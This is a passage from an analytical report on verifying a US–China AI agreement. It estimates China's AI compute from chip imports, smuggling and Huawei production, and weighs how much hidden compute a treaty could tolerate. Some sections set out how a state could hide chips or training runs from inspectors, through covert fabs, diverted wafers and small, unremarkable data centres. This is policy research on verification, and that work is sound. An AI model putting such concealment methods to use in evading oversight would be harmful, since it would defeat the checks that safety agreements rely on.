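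However, a ceiling based on HBM supply covers only chips that use HBM. It would miss the 950PR, another version of the 950 that Huawei designed, which probably uses something close to LPDDR, the slower memory found in phones. CXMT makes plenty of LPDDR. The 950PR has the same dies as the 950DT and so the same rated computing power, though it is less useful for tasks that depend on fast memory.

Huawei's designers have also changed how much compute a wafer provides. The 910C's dies measure about 665 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, their yield is 18%, which gives about seven chips per wafer, or 5.5 H100e. The 950's smaller dies give 25 chips per wafer, or nearly 13 H100e. Huawei may therefore have more than doubled the compute from each wafer without buying new machines.

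Estimates of domestic chip output also depend on when CXMT expands its HBM production. SemiAnalysis, which published the work by Patel and colleagues, expects that production to increase from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 in December and that turning a new wafer into a finished chip takes five months. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM by a factor of four. Both are sensible, but output could be several times higher if CXMT expanded early in the year.

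### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The best-known official figure comes from Kessler, who told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends that year, according to 聯合新聞網's *美商務部談出口管制 限縮華為AI晶片產量*. In September, Patel and colleagues called that number far too low and put the year's output at 805,000. The same month, KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* cited people familiar with the plans. The Wall Street Journal's sources later gave a much higher figure for 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate agrees with it. US officials do not appear to have published a figure for 2026.

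| Source | Date | Huawei's output in 2025 | Huawei's output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | June 2025 | At most 200,000 | |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| KrASIA | September 2025 | | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies in all |
| Wall Street Journal's sources | 2026 | About 750,000 | 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million (880,000 H100e) |

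Kessler, who presumably had access to classified intelligence, gave his figure as a maximum. If the independent estimates are right, it was too low by a factor of four. He may have been counting only chips with Chinese-made dies, which would explain much of the gap, but the press account doesn't give his method. He was also defending the controls his agency enforces, though he warned Congress not to be complacent.

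Huawei's revenue supports the higher estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company earned $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025. That is an average of $37,500 per chip if it sold 200,000 chips, or $9,300 if it sold 805,000. TrendForce, a market research firm, says that a 910C board cost around 90,000 yuan, or about $13,000, at the beginning of 2026, which is closer to the lower average, and the 910B was a weaker chip.

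Patel and colleagues were much further off for 2026. They expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025 and leave Huawei with only what CXMT could make. They also considered slower memory unsuitable for leading AI models. Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips shows where the rest came from:

- 750,000 950PRs use slower memory.
- 430,000 910Cs use the remaining foreign stockpile, which lasted longer because smuggled memory had met part of the demand in 2025.
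- 240,000 950DTs use domestic HBM.
- 80,000 950DTs use smuggled HBM.

The 240,000 chips with domestic HBM are close to the forecast of 250,000 to 300,000, but partly by luck, because a 950DT needs half as many HBM stacks as a 910C. The forecast still went wrong, mainly because Huawei had other sources of memory. A government trying to evade a cap would also look for other sources.

KrASIA's figure may be low for a simpler reason. 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 two-die chips, about half the number the Journal later reported. Either Huawei raised its production plans or someone confused dies with chips.

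The close match between Epoch AI and the Journal is weaker confirmation than it looks, because half of Epoch AI's total is the 750,000 950PRs, which is Huawei's reported production target and not a calculation from wafers or memory. The summary of the Journal's report gives 750,000 as the plan for the Ascend 950 without separating the 950PR from the 950DT. If that number covers both, it already includes Epoch AI's 320,000 950DTs, and Epoch AI's total should be nearer 1.2 million. Prices and orders fit the lower number. At prices from the start of 2026, the 950PRs and 910Cs alone would bring in about $12 billion, which is what Huawei expected to earn from its AI processors that year.

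Huawei has not published a total. Kiến Thức's Vietnamese article *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports a claim by Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China, but he gave no sales figures. He has also said that customers have installed more than 1,000 of Huawei's large 910C systems, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026). If each system has the standard 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs in total, a lower bound consistent with the independent estimates.

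Huawei has been more open about its shortages. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand. Customers who ordered 950DTs late in the year may have to wait until the second half of 2027. This suggests that Huawei is selling everything it can make, but it is little help in estimating how much that is.

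Converting the chips to H100e adds another uncertainty. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than on paper because the company's software is less mature than Nvidia's. But DeepSeek has released results in which a 950DT runs models at 30% to 40% of the speed of Nvidia's B200. Since a B200 counts as 2.5 H100e, a 950DT would be worth 0.75 to 1 H100e for running models, instead of 0.5. DeepSeek wrote its own software for the chip, so other users may do worse.

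### Secret factories

The estimates so far assume that outsiders know where the factories are. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret factory cannot make frontier AI chips today because it would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. Smaller secret factories would become useful as the amount of compute needed for dangerous AI falls. They think even these factories would be easier to find than a hidden data centre that mattered at the same compute threshold, but they do not model this.

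They also point out that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used for the most advanced chips. This is less reassuring for China, because SMIC makes Ascend dies without EUV. Patel and colleagues say that one of ASML's older machines is good enough for these dies and that ASML can still sell it to China, even to some SMIC plants. A state could stockpile such machines before it signed an agreement.

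Even a small secret plant could matter. With 1,000 wafers a month, about 2% of SMIC's advanced capacity, and a 35% yield, it could make enough dies for 300,000 950-type chips a year, or 150,000 H100e. Its operators would have more trouble getting the memory. They would need either 1.2 million HBM stacks, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from all Chinese suppliers in 2026, or to use slower memory.

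It would probably be easier to hide production inside a known factory. If SMIC had 60,000 advanced wafers a month and quietly moved 5% of them from phone processors to AI chips, it could make dies for another 460,000 H100e a year, and satellite images would not show the change. Outsiders do not even agree on SMIC's total capacity. Patel and colleagues put it at 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, the Wall Street Journal reports about 30,000 for all Chinese chipmakers, and an expansion plan described by Tom's Hardware implies a starting point of 20,000.

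Huawei's own factories are a partial test of whether chip production can be kept secret, and the buildings were harder to hide than their ownership or output. Analysts discovered the factories from equipment purchases and construction, even though Huawei used a network of shell companies. Tom's Hardware reports that the ownership of two new plants is still unclear, and that once fully running they could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines.

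### Adding up the terms

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025. Adding its range for smuggled compute, 290,000 to 1.6 million, gives a total of roughly 1.5 to 2.8 million H100e, with a central value of about 1.9 million. The total covers chips inside China but not capacity rented abroad.

The range is probably a little low. Legal imports of 460,000 H100e and Huawei's 700,000 already make nearly 1.2 million, which suggests that Epoch AI's figure leaves out the nine smaller Chinese chipmakers. Including them adds about 200,000. The range also treats legal imports and domestic production as exactly known. Using ChinaTalk's ranges for those two terms and Epoch AI's for smuggling gives:

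| Term | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
| Domestic production | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1.1 million |
| Diverted chips | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| Total (H100e) | 1.2 million | 2.0 million | 3.3 million |

The three terms are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest. If their errors are independent, the 90% range for the total is closer to 1.5 to 3.0 million. A treaty partner can't count on independence, so 3.3 million is the safer upper limit. Even if the three ranges are right, the chance that the true total exceeds this limit could be as high as 15%, because each term has a 5% chance of exceeding the top of its range.

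A limit that doesn't depend on guessing how much smuggling went undetected would be much higher. It would start with the 3.8 million H100e of foreign-made chips that could be in China. The 13 million memory stacks are enough for up to another 1.25 million H100e of Ascends, and smuggled memory and the smaller chipmakers add about 300,000. The total is over 5 million H100e, more than twice the central estimate.

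There may also be an official Chinese figure. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100e if officials measured 16-bit operations, which is near the low end of the estimates, but only 800,000 if they measured 8-bit operations. It is unclear whether they counted smuggled chips, and nobody outside China has verified the number.

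### Why the total looks better known than its parts

The top of the range for smuggled compute is five and a half times the bottom. For the total of 1.5 to 2.8 million H100e, the top is less than twice the bottom. The ratio is smaller because the total adds the same 1.2 million to both ends, but the gap between them is still 1.3 million H100e. The estimate is useful for comparing China with the United States but less useful for checking a cap of 2 million H100e, because China could be half a million below the cap or 800,000 above it.

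The balance among the sources is also changing quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, more than in all previous years combined. Domestic chips made up about two-thirds of the compute from legal and domestic sources at the end of 2025. Adding Huawei's projected 2026 output would raise that share to about 80%, before counting other Chinese chipmakers' output or any new imports.

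Domestic chips are also losing the foreign parts that made them traceable. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 used foreign memory, but only about a third of the Ascends in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate do. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the stockpile during 2026, and Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-year. After that, unless smuggling continues, the main foreign purchases left to trace will be chipmaking machines, which China may have bought years earlier and can keep using for many more. CXMT has already begun small-scale production of HBM3E, a more advanced type of memory, and plans to expand it in 2027, according to TrendForce.

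How much this matters depends on how fast production grows. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a million H100e a year by 2028 if it has only domestic HBM. In a rough scenario that is deliberately optimistic about China's memory makers, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. A 10% error in estimating that year's output would be 1.2 to 1.8 million H100e, about as much as the highest estimate of all the AI compute smuggled into China through 2025.

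## How much hidden compute an agreement could tolerate

An error of a million H100e matters only if a state could do something dangerous with a million hidden H100e. The parties to an agreement could set their tolerance for hidden compute as an absolute amount, such as the number of AI chips that one forbidden training run needs. They could set it as a ratio, so that a hidden project never has more than a small fraction of the known compute. Or they could estimate how long a hidden project would take to produce something dangerous, and accept any stock too small to do so while the agreement lasts.

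How much hidden compute an agreement could tolerate depends greatly on whether it aims to prevent any breach of a training limit or only a decisive lead. A hidden stock of 500,000 H100e is about 1,700 times what a state would need to break the strictest training limit discussed below within 100 days. But according to the most detailed plan for a US–China agreement, a project with that stock would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead.

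### The nuclear model

Nuclear inspectors use an absolute threshold, the IAEA's "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect a loss of that size in about the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon, which means within a month for separated plutonium and within a year for low-enriched uranium.

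Accounting alone can miss such a loss even though the target is fixed. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could disappear within the margin of error. The IAEA therefore uses seals and cameras as well as measurements. A 1% error in counting the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 would be about 200,000 H100e.

The comparison with compute fails in several ways. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on physics, but the compute needed to train a given model falls every year. A state with half the chips can train for twice as long, but waiting doesn't help a state with half a significant quantity of plutonium. A state can also copy a finished model for almost nothing, but it needs more plutonium for each new bomb. And physicists know what a bomb requires, but nobody knows what scale of training would produce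 dangerous capabilities, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges.

### The chips behind a forbidden training run

Negotiators can still pick a limit on training and work out how many chips would break it:

operations in a run = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

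An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If an H100 achieves 40% of its maximum rate, it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

Published proposals set very different limits. Aguirre proposes 10²⁷ operations, as do Miotti and colleagues, while Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵ and Scher and colleagues propose 10²⁴. The table shows how many H100e a state would need to reach each limit, depending on how long it is willing to wait.

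| Limit (operations) | 100 days | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 79,000 | 26,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 790 | 260 |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 79 | 26 |

These figures could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Scher and colleagues' estimates of training costs assume 50% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. On that assumption, a 10²⁷ FLOP run would need only about 116,000 H100s for 100 days. A hidden project that had to split its chips among many small sites would probably get less than 40% utilization. Both corrections are small compared with the thousandfold difference between the proposals.

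Even the loosest limit, 290,000 H100e, is too tight to verify with the evidence in the previous sections. That figure happens to be the low end of Epoch AI's range for the compute smuggled to China through 2025. The median, 660,000 H100e, could complete a 10²⁷ run in 44 days. Most of the smuggled chips are probably doing ordinary commercial work, but outsiders who can't see them can't rule out a secret training run. The combined range for all the compute in China is 1.3 million H100e wide, enough for four such runs at once. If analysts traced enough owners to leave only a million H100e unexplained worldwide, as Koopmanschap and Barten hope, the remainder would still be more than three times the limit.

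A single smuggler could supply enough chips to exceed the lower limits. The 1,776 chips from the Hao Global case could perform 10²⁵ operations in about five and a half months and 10²⁴ in 16 days. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the 290 H100e needed for a 10²⁴ run would cost about $5 million. No estimate of a large country's purchases could rule out an amount that small.

### Why Scher and colleagues set the limit so low

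Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task). Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100e. A 16-H100e cluster would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴.

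They prefer a low limit because setting it too high could be disastrous. They also expect developers to get more out of each operation by the time an agreement begins, which would make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations more capable than it would be today. Some models near the frontier in 2025 were only slightly above the limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, which would require between 1,100 and 1,500 H100s running for 100 days.

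Scher and colleagues also argue that verification is practical because frontier development needs thousands of AI chips. This is consistent with a limit that 290 chips could break if the limit includes a safety margin. A state that secretly trained a model with 10²⁴ operations would violate the agreement, but the model would probably be no better than those anyone can already download. On this reading, the parties could at first tolerate more than 290 hidden H100e, perhaps several thousand, without serious danger.

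The margin would shrink as algorithms improved, which is one reason the draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. A compute count doesn't show whether a state is obeying those bans, so Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check.

### Plan A and the case for a larger tolerance

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario it recommends. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group gives this plan or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

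Under the plan, the two governments would let chip companies sell only to licensed customers. They would also trace existing chips and move them to data centres the other side could audit. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, says the forecasters expect the governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, though he is not listed as an author.

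A supplement to the scenario estimates how much compute China could hide if it started diverting chips a year before the deal and both governments were competent, China at hiding chips and the United States at enforcing the plan. The forecasters are 80% confident that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Their median is about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds the project later. The scenario's secret Chinese project has a smaller stock of about 500,000 H100e, in a world that has about 200 million at the start of 2029.

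Alexander describes the missing 1.5% as a share of China's chips, but the supplement's range is a share of the world's. If China had 10% of the world's AI compute, then 1.4% of the world's total would be 14% of China's, and the United States could be sure of seeing only 86% of what China had. The share of the world's compute is more useful for judging a race to build better AI, because the hidden project competes with visible projects everywhere. But if an agreement capped China's total, the share of China's compute would matter more, and 14% could be a serious violation.

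The forecasters' range looks low compared with estimates of smuggling so far. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100e, was about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, twice the top of the range. But smuggled chips in a commercial data centre may not be hidden from inspectors with the access that Plan A provides. The same amount would also be only 0.3% of a stock of 200 million H100e. Reaching that stock would require tenfold growth in three years, or about 2.2-fold a year, a little slower than the growth Epoch AI recently measured.

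China could obtain the 500,000 H100e without smuggling by diverting half of one year's domestic output before auditors arrived at the factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a million H100e a year by 2028 with domestic memory alone.

### Why a hidden project might need more than a decade

The forecasters combine their estimates of hidden compute with a model of AI progress to estimate how long the secret project would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The main inputs are how many chips the secret project has, how much compute the visible projects use, and how many of their algorithmic discoveries reach the secret project. Alexander puts the time needed at "somewhere north of a decade."

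In the scenario, the pause begins in early 2030, about a year before an uncontrolled race would have produced superintelligence, yet the secret project seems to need until about 2044. One reader doubted that a year's work could take more than ten years. One of the forecasters replied that compute largely determines the speed of progress. About half of the world's 200 million H100e would have been used for AI research and development, and the secret project has only 500,000, or one two-hundredth as much.

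If the speed of research were proportional to compute, a year's work would take 200 years. A 14-year delay is roughly what we would expect if speed rose with the square root of compute, since the square root of 200 is about 14. The forecasters' own model is more complicated, but this simple rule shows how sensitive the delay is to the size of the stock. The delay would be about eight years with 1.5 million H100e, the forecasters' median for what China could acquire, and six years with 2.8 million, which is 1.4% of the world's total.

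The forecasters call their analysis a best guess. Team members had different intuitions while writing the scenario, and they list covert projects among the topics where more research could improve the plan. They expect that by 2040 lie detectors and better monitoring technology will settle whether a secret project exists. They think the other side would very likely discover a project of this size even without that technology, though they are less sure of this.

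Plan A treats the decade as a deadline. Its authors want the agreement to have achieved its purpose, which is to make advanced AI safe, before a secret project could catch up. They also doubt that the deal would last much longer. Alexander points to New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which lapsed in 2026 after Russia's war in Ukraine had undermined it. (A tolerance based on time therefore needs a forecast of politics as well as of technology.)

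Hidden chips could also do harm while progress towards superintelligence is slow, because the state could use them to run models it already has. One reader estimated that 1.5 million H100e would match at least 1.5 million human brains, assuming that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Nobody knows how to turn that much computation into that many human-level workers, but if somebody found a way, the size of the visible stock would offer less protection.

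### Falling compute needs and leaked algorithms

Scher and Thiergart cite a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. At that rate, a model that takes 290,000 H100e to train at the start of an agreement would take 2,900 after a little over four years and 290 after a little over six. An absolute tolerance for hidden compute would have to fall just as quickly.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They argue that monitoring known chips can keep working even as the compute requirement falls, since inspectors watch each chip individually. Tracking new chips from the factory also keeps working for some time. Searching for chips that a state has already hidden fails much sooner, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check.

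If an agreement controlled all new chips, the hidden stock could not grow and would slowly wear out. One participant in the discussion of Plan A thinks that most AI chips fail after about five years, which would badly hurt a project that could not replace them. Better algorithms could more than make up for the loss. If their efficiency tripled each year, algorithms would be 243 times as efficient after five years. Even if nine-tenths of the chips had failed, the rest could do work that would have required 24 times the original stock with the original algorithms.

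This assumes that the secret project learns about every improvement. Plan A would make learning about them easier, because it requires AI companies to publish their research so that outsiders can judge its safety. The forecasters accept that any secret project would immediately learn of a new kind of algorithm. They want regulators to favour progress from larger training runs and from improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of training exercises or software designed for particular hardware.

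How well this would work depends on how much algorithmic progress a small project can use. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion claims that about 90% of this progress depends on having a lot of compute. If the secret project could use only a tenth of each year's improvement (measured on a logarithmic scale), its compute needs would take about 42 years to fall a hundredfold, instead of four. The participant gives no evidence for the claim, but if it were true, it would do much to justify a large tolerance.

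Other participants doubt that regulators can control the pace of research. One imagines a small agency that gets a vague report of a better training method and takes months to respond, by which time several companies have copied the method. He thinks regulation could slow progress by no more than a factor of two. The hundredfold fall would then take a little over eight years, still less than the decade the plan needs. According to another participant, one of the Project's members has since agreed that regulation has to cause most of the slowdown, because publication alone won't remove the incentive to innovate.

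A stricter option is to restrict publication. One critic wants to limit AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, and to station Chinese officials full-time in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm and could run it in secret. The critic answered that he mainly wanted to delay such a discovery, and that human extinction would probably follow even if only the two governments had the algorithm.

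No tolerance would work if a dangerous AI took little enough compute to train. Alexander writes that once a university's computers are enough, agreements between rivals who distrust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines.

### If the visible chips disappear

The ratio can also change because the visible stock shrinks. One participant in the Project's discussion proposed a more drastic agreement, in which both sides destroy a large share of their AI chips and of the factories and machines that make them. He argued that if the agreement later collapsed, the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry, which would leave time to negotiate another agreement.

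One of the forecasters replied that a secret project with 100,000 AI chips would gain little under Plan A but might gain a lot in such a world. A stock of 100,000 H100e is 0.05% of 200 million visible H100e, but it would be 10% if the parties kept only a million. Over a decade, the project might also make its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient, while nobody else had the chips to compete. Scher and colleagues' draft creates a milder version of this problem. It lets people keep using existing AI but caps visible training runs at 10²⁴ operations, so in 100 days a secret project with 290,000 H100e could do a run a thousand times larger than any legal one.

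The proposer thought that destroying the chips would make cheating less useful. Plan A leaves huge data centres, robots and drones in place, and a state with a secretly built, smarter AI might use it to plan how to seize some of them. Without them, the state would first have to build factories and armies, which other countries would notice. The forecaster thought the answer was unclear. A large visible stock lets legal projects stay ahead of a hidden one, but it also gives whoever breaks the agreement more to seize. Tom Davidson, another critic, calls the extra compute "dry tinder", since companies could quickly redirect it to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed.

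### Whether the risk of discovery would deter cheating

A state that could hide enough chips might still decide against it. In the simplest model, cheating does not pay if

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

The participant who proposed dismantling the industry puts the chance that espionage would uncover a secret project at over 70%. At 70%, the penalty has to be only about 1.4 times the gain, compared with ten times at 10%.

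The parties could also use the inequality to set a tolerance. A larger hidden stock offers a larger gain, but it also involves more suppliers, buildings and employees that could reveal it. The parties can accept a poor chance of finding small stocks as long as those stocks are not worth much. Plan A aims to keep their value low by letting the visible projects grow.

Participants in the discussion disagree about how large the gain from cheating would be. One thinks governments worried enough to sign such an agreement would be too afraid of AI to build it in secret. Another replies that each government could still gain power over its rival by building a somewhat stronger AI than the two would agree to. More fear would lead them to agree on a lower cap, but each would still want to exceed it. Each participant could be right about some governments, so the gain is hard to estimate in advance.

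A cheating state may also escape the penalty if the other side finds its project only after it has produced a decisive advantage. The relevant chance is therefore that of discovery before then, which is lower for a project that works quickly.

Punishment can also hurt the country that imposes it. Plan A relies on the threat of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's AI chips but would lose its own in return. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the scenario, objects that Plan A has no milder way to settle disputes. Neither government is likely to wreck a large part of both economies because the other is suspected of hiding 50,000 chips, so a small violation might carry no credible penalty. One of the scenario's authors replied that open research combined with the threat would still be better than the current situation, and invited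 critics to suggest a better procedure.

The critique also compares the threat with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air. Evidence that a rival is close to dangerous AI would come from experts who often disagree, which makes the threat less believable. A government could also use the threat for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, for example, China might gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' compute.

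An innocent state might suffer the penalty as well, as Iraq did when it could not prove that it had destroyed its weapons. If a state risks punishment even when it complies, then cheating adds only the difference between the two risks, and the condition becomes

(chance of punishment if cheating − chance of punishment if complying) × cost of punishment > gain from cheating

Suppose a state has a 70% chance of being punished if it cheats and a 20% chance if it complies. To deter cheating, the penalty has to be at least twice the gain from cheating. If the chances were 70% and 65%, it would have to be at least 20 times the gain. Under a cap of 2 million H100e, a rival might estimate China's total at 1.5 to 2.8 million, and that estimate could look much the same whether China was complying or exceeding the cap by several hundred thousand. If the rival decided on punishment from that estimate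 alone, the two chances would be nearly equal, and even a very harsh penalty would give China little reason to comply.

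## Counting chips compared with finding large clusters

If a government cannot tell from its estimate whether a rival is cheating, it could look for any hidden chips instead. An undeclared data centre full of AI chips would be far better evidence of a breach than an estimated total of 1.5 to 2.8 million H100e.

Counting chips puts an upper bound on how much compute a state has but doesn't show where it is. A million unexplained H100e could be in one building, in a thousand small ones, or in crates. Searching for large clusters doesn't bound the total. Even if analysts were sure they had found every cluster above 10,000 H100e, the state could still have any number of clusters of 9,000. Which method is more useful therefore depends on what the agreement caps.

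| Cap on | Count of chips alone | Search for sites alone |
|---|---|---|
| A state's total | Can show compliance if the upper limit is below the cap | Can expose a breach but not show compliance |
| Any one cluster | Rules out only clusters larger than the whole unexplained stock | Can show compliance if searchers reliably find every site above the cap |
| Any one training run | Rules out runs that need more chips than the unexplained stock | Rules out runs in one large cluster, but not runs spread over small ones |

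Counting chips puts only a weak limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if a million chips remained unexplained, no hidden cluster could have more than a million chips. But that is about five times the number in Colossus, the xAI data centre in Memphis that was one of the world's largest in 2025.

### What gives a large site away

A big cluster of AI chips needs a large power supply, and it needs a lot of cooling because the chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 8,000 American homes. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the outward signs become harder to detect as sites get smaller.

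| Size of site | Power | Cooling | Similar buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Few of the same size |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Cooling equipment is the best clue in overhead imagery. A building for 10,000 H100s could cover as little as 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so rows of towers beside such a small building would be unusual. But cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 100 H100s could fit in a 12-metre container and show nothing unusual on the outside.

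Electricity records are less distinctive. Data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, which distinguishes them from most offices and shops but not from smelters, paper mills, chip factories or cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with an estimated combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China. An outsider would also need the rival's electricity companies to share their records, and a site that generated its own power would not appear in them.

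Instruments can pick up the noise and vibration of cooling fans and compressors, but only from nearby, so analysts can use them to confirm suspicions about a particular building but not to search a country. Intercepting internet traffic is unlikely to expose a training run inside one building, because the chips exchange most of their data over an internal network.

All the physical signs depend on power and not directly on computing capacity, so more efficient chips make a given amount of compute easier to hide. A B200 uses about 1.4 times as much power as an H100 but counts as 2.5 H100e, so a 10 MW site full of B200s would hold roughly 17,500 H100e. An agreement that relied on finding every site above 10,000 H100e would already require finding sites of less than 6 MW.

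### How well searches have worked

The main evidence that satellite images can reveal smaller sites comes from a data centre classifier that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every facility above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

This is too little data to show that detection stops working at 10 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the dividing line could be anywhere between 3.2 MW and the smallest site the classifier recognised. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites, since a classifier that recognised half of them on average would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The perfect score for large sites is similarly inconclusive. If there were 30 of them, a classifier that missed one in ten on average would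 still have a 4% chance of recognising them all.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is less optimistic. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, considers satellite photographs good for tracking construction at known sites but "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". Even very large data centres can look too generic to pick out, and some of Amazon's designs may show no clear sign of their cooling. She says automated detection is still mostly a concept.

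Part of the disagreement may arise because recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than finding one in a whole country. If a state had a million buildings large enough to check and a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to investigate a thousand false leads to find perhaps a few dozen hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat satellite images as a first filter and expect analysts to confirm the results by other means.

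Once analysts know where a site is, they can learn a lot about it from aerial and satellite images. Images with a resolution of 50 centimetres show substations, backup generators and cooling towers. A flight over Colossus in April 2025 revealed 35 gas turbines, though xAI's permits were for only 15. That same month, the company building a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but satellite images showed it had not finished the foundations.

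Estimating a large cluster's computing capacity is harder than finding it. Epoch AI estimated from the cooling equipment at Colossus that the site could use 200 to 500 MW, a range that includes the published figure of 300 MW. At one kilowatt per H100, that range corresponds to 200,000 to 500,000 chips.

Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months to complete, so searchers have many chances to notice a new one before it starts operating. They would have fewer if the state put its chips in existing buildings, as operators of smaller data centres often do. Thermal images, which show the heat a site gives off, might help. In March 2026 the imaging company SatVu launched a satellite that measures heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects this to be fine enough to show useful detail, but has not tested this on data centres.

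Public researchers have located only a small part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* catalogues sites using satellite images, permits and other public information, and counts buildings with the same owner or operator as one site if they are within roughly 10 kilometres of each other. These sites hold about 15% of the world's AI chips, while 78% of the world's AI chips have a known owner.

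404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that some data centres are so obscure that no news reports or databases mention them, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. A single 100 MW site could have 100,000 H100e, about a third of what a state would need to break the loosest proposed training limit in 100 days.

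Coverage of China is especially poor. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes an older dataset of more than 500 systems that captured an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI reports that the dataset covered 43% of Meta's capacity in early 2025, but only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. Its coverage of all Chinese 16-bit computing power between 2020 and 2024 was higher, at 10% to 20%, but that figure depends on an IDC estimate of the Chinese total.

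None of these percentages is the probability of detecting a site. Epoch AI's catalogue focuses on the largest sites and uses public sources, while an intelligence agency has informants and better satellites. But most of the owners in the catalogue were not trying to hide anything.

### The chance of finding a hidden site

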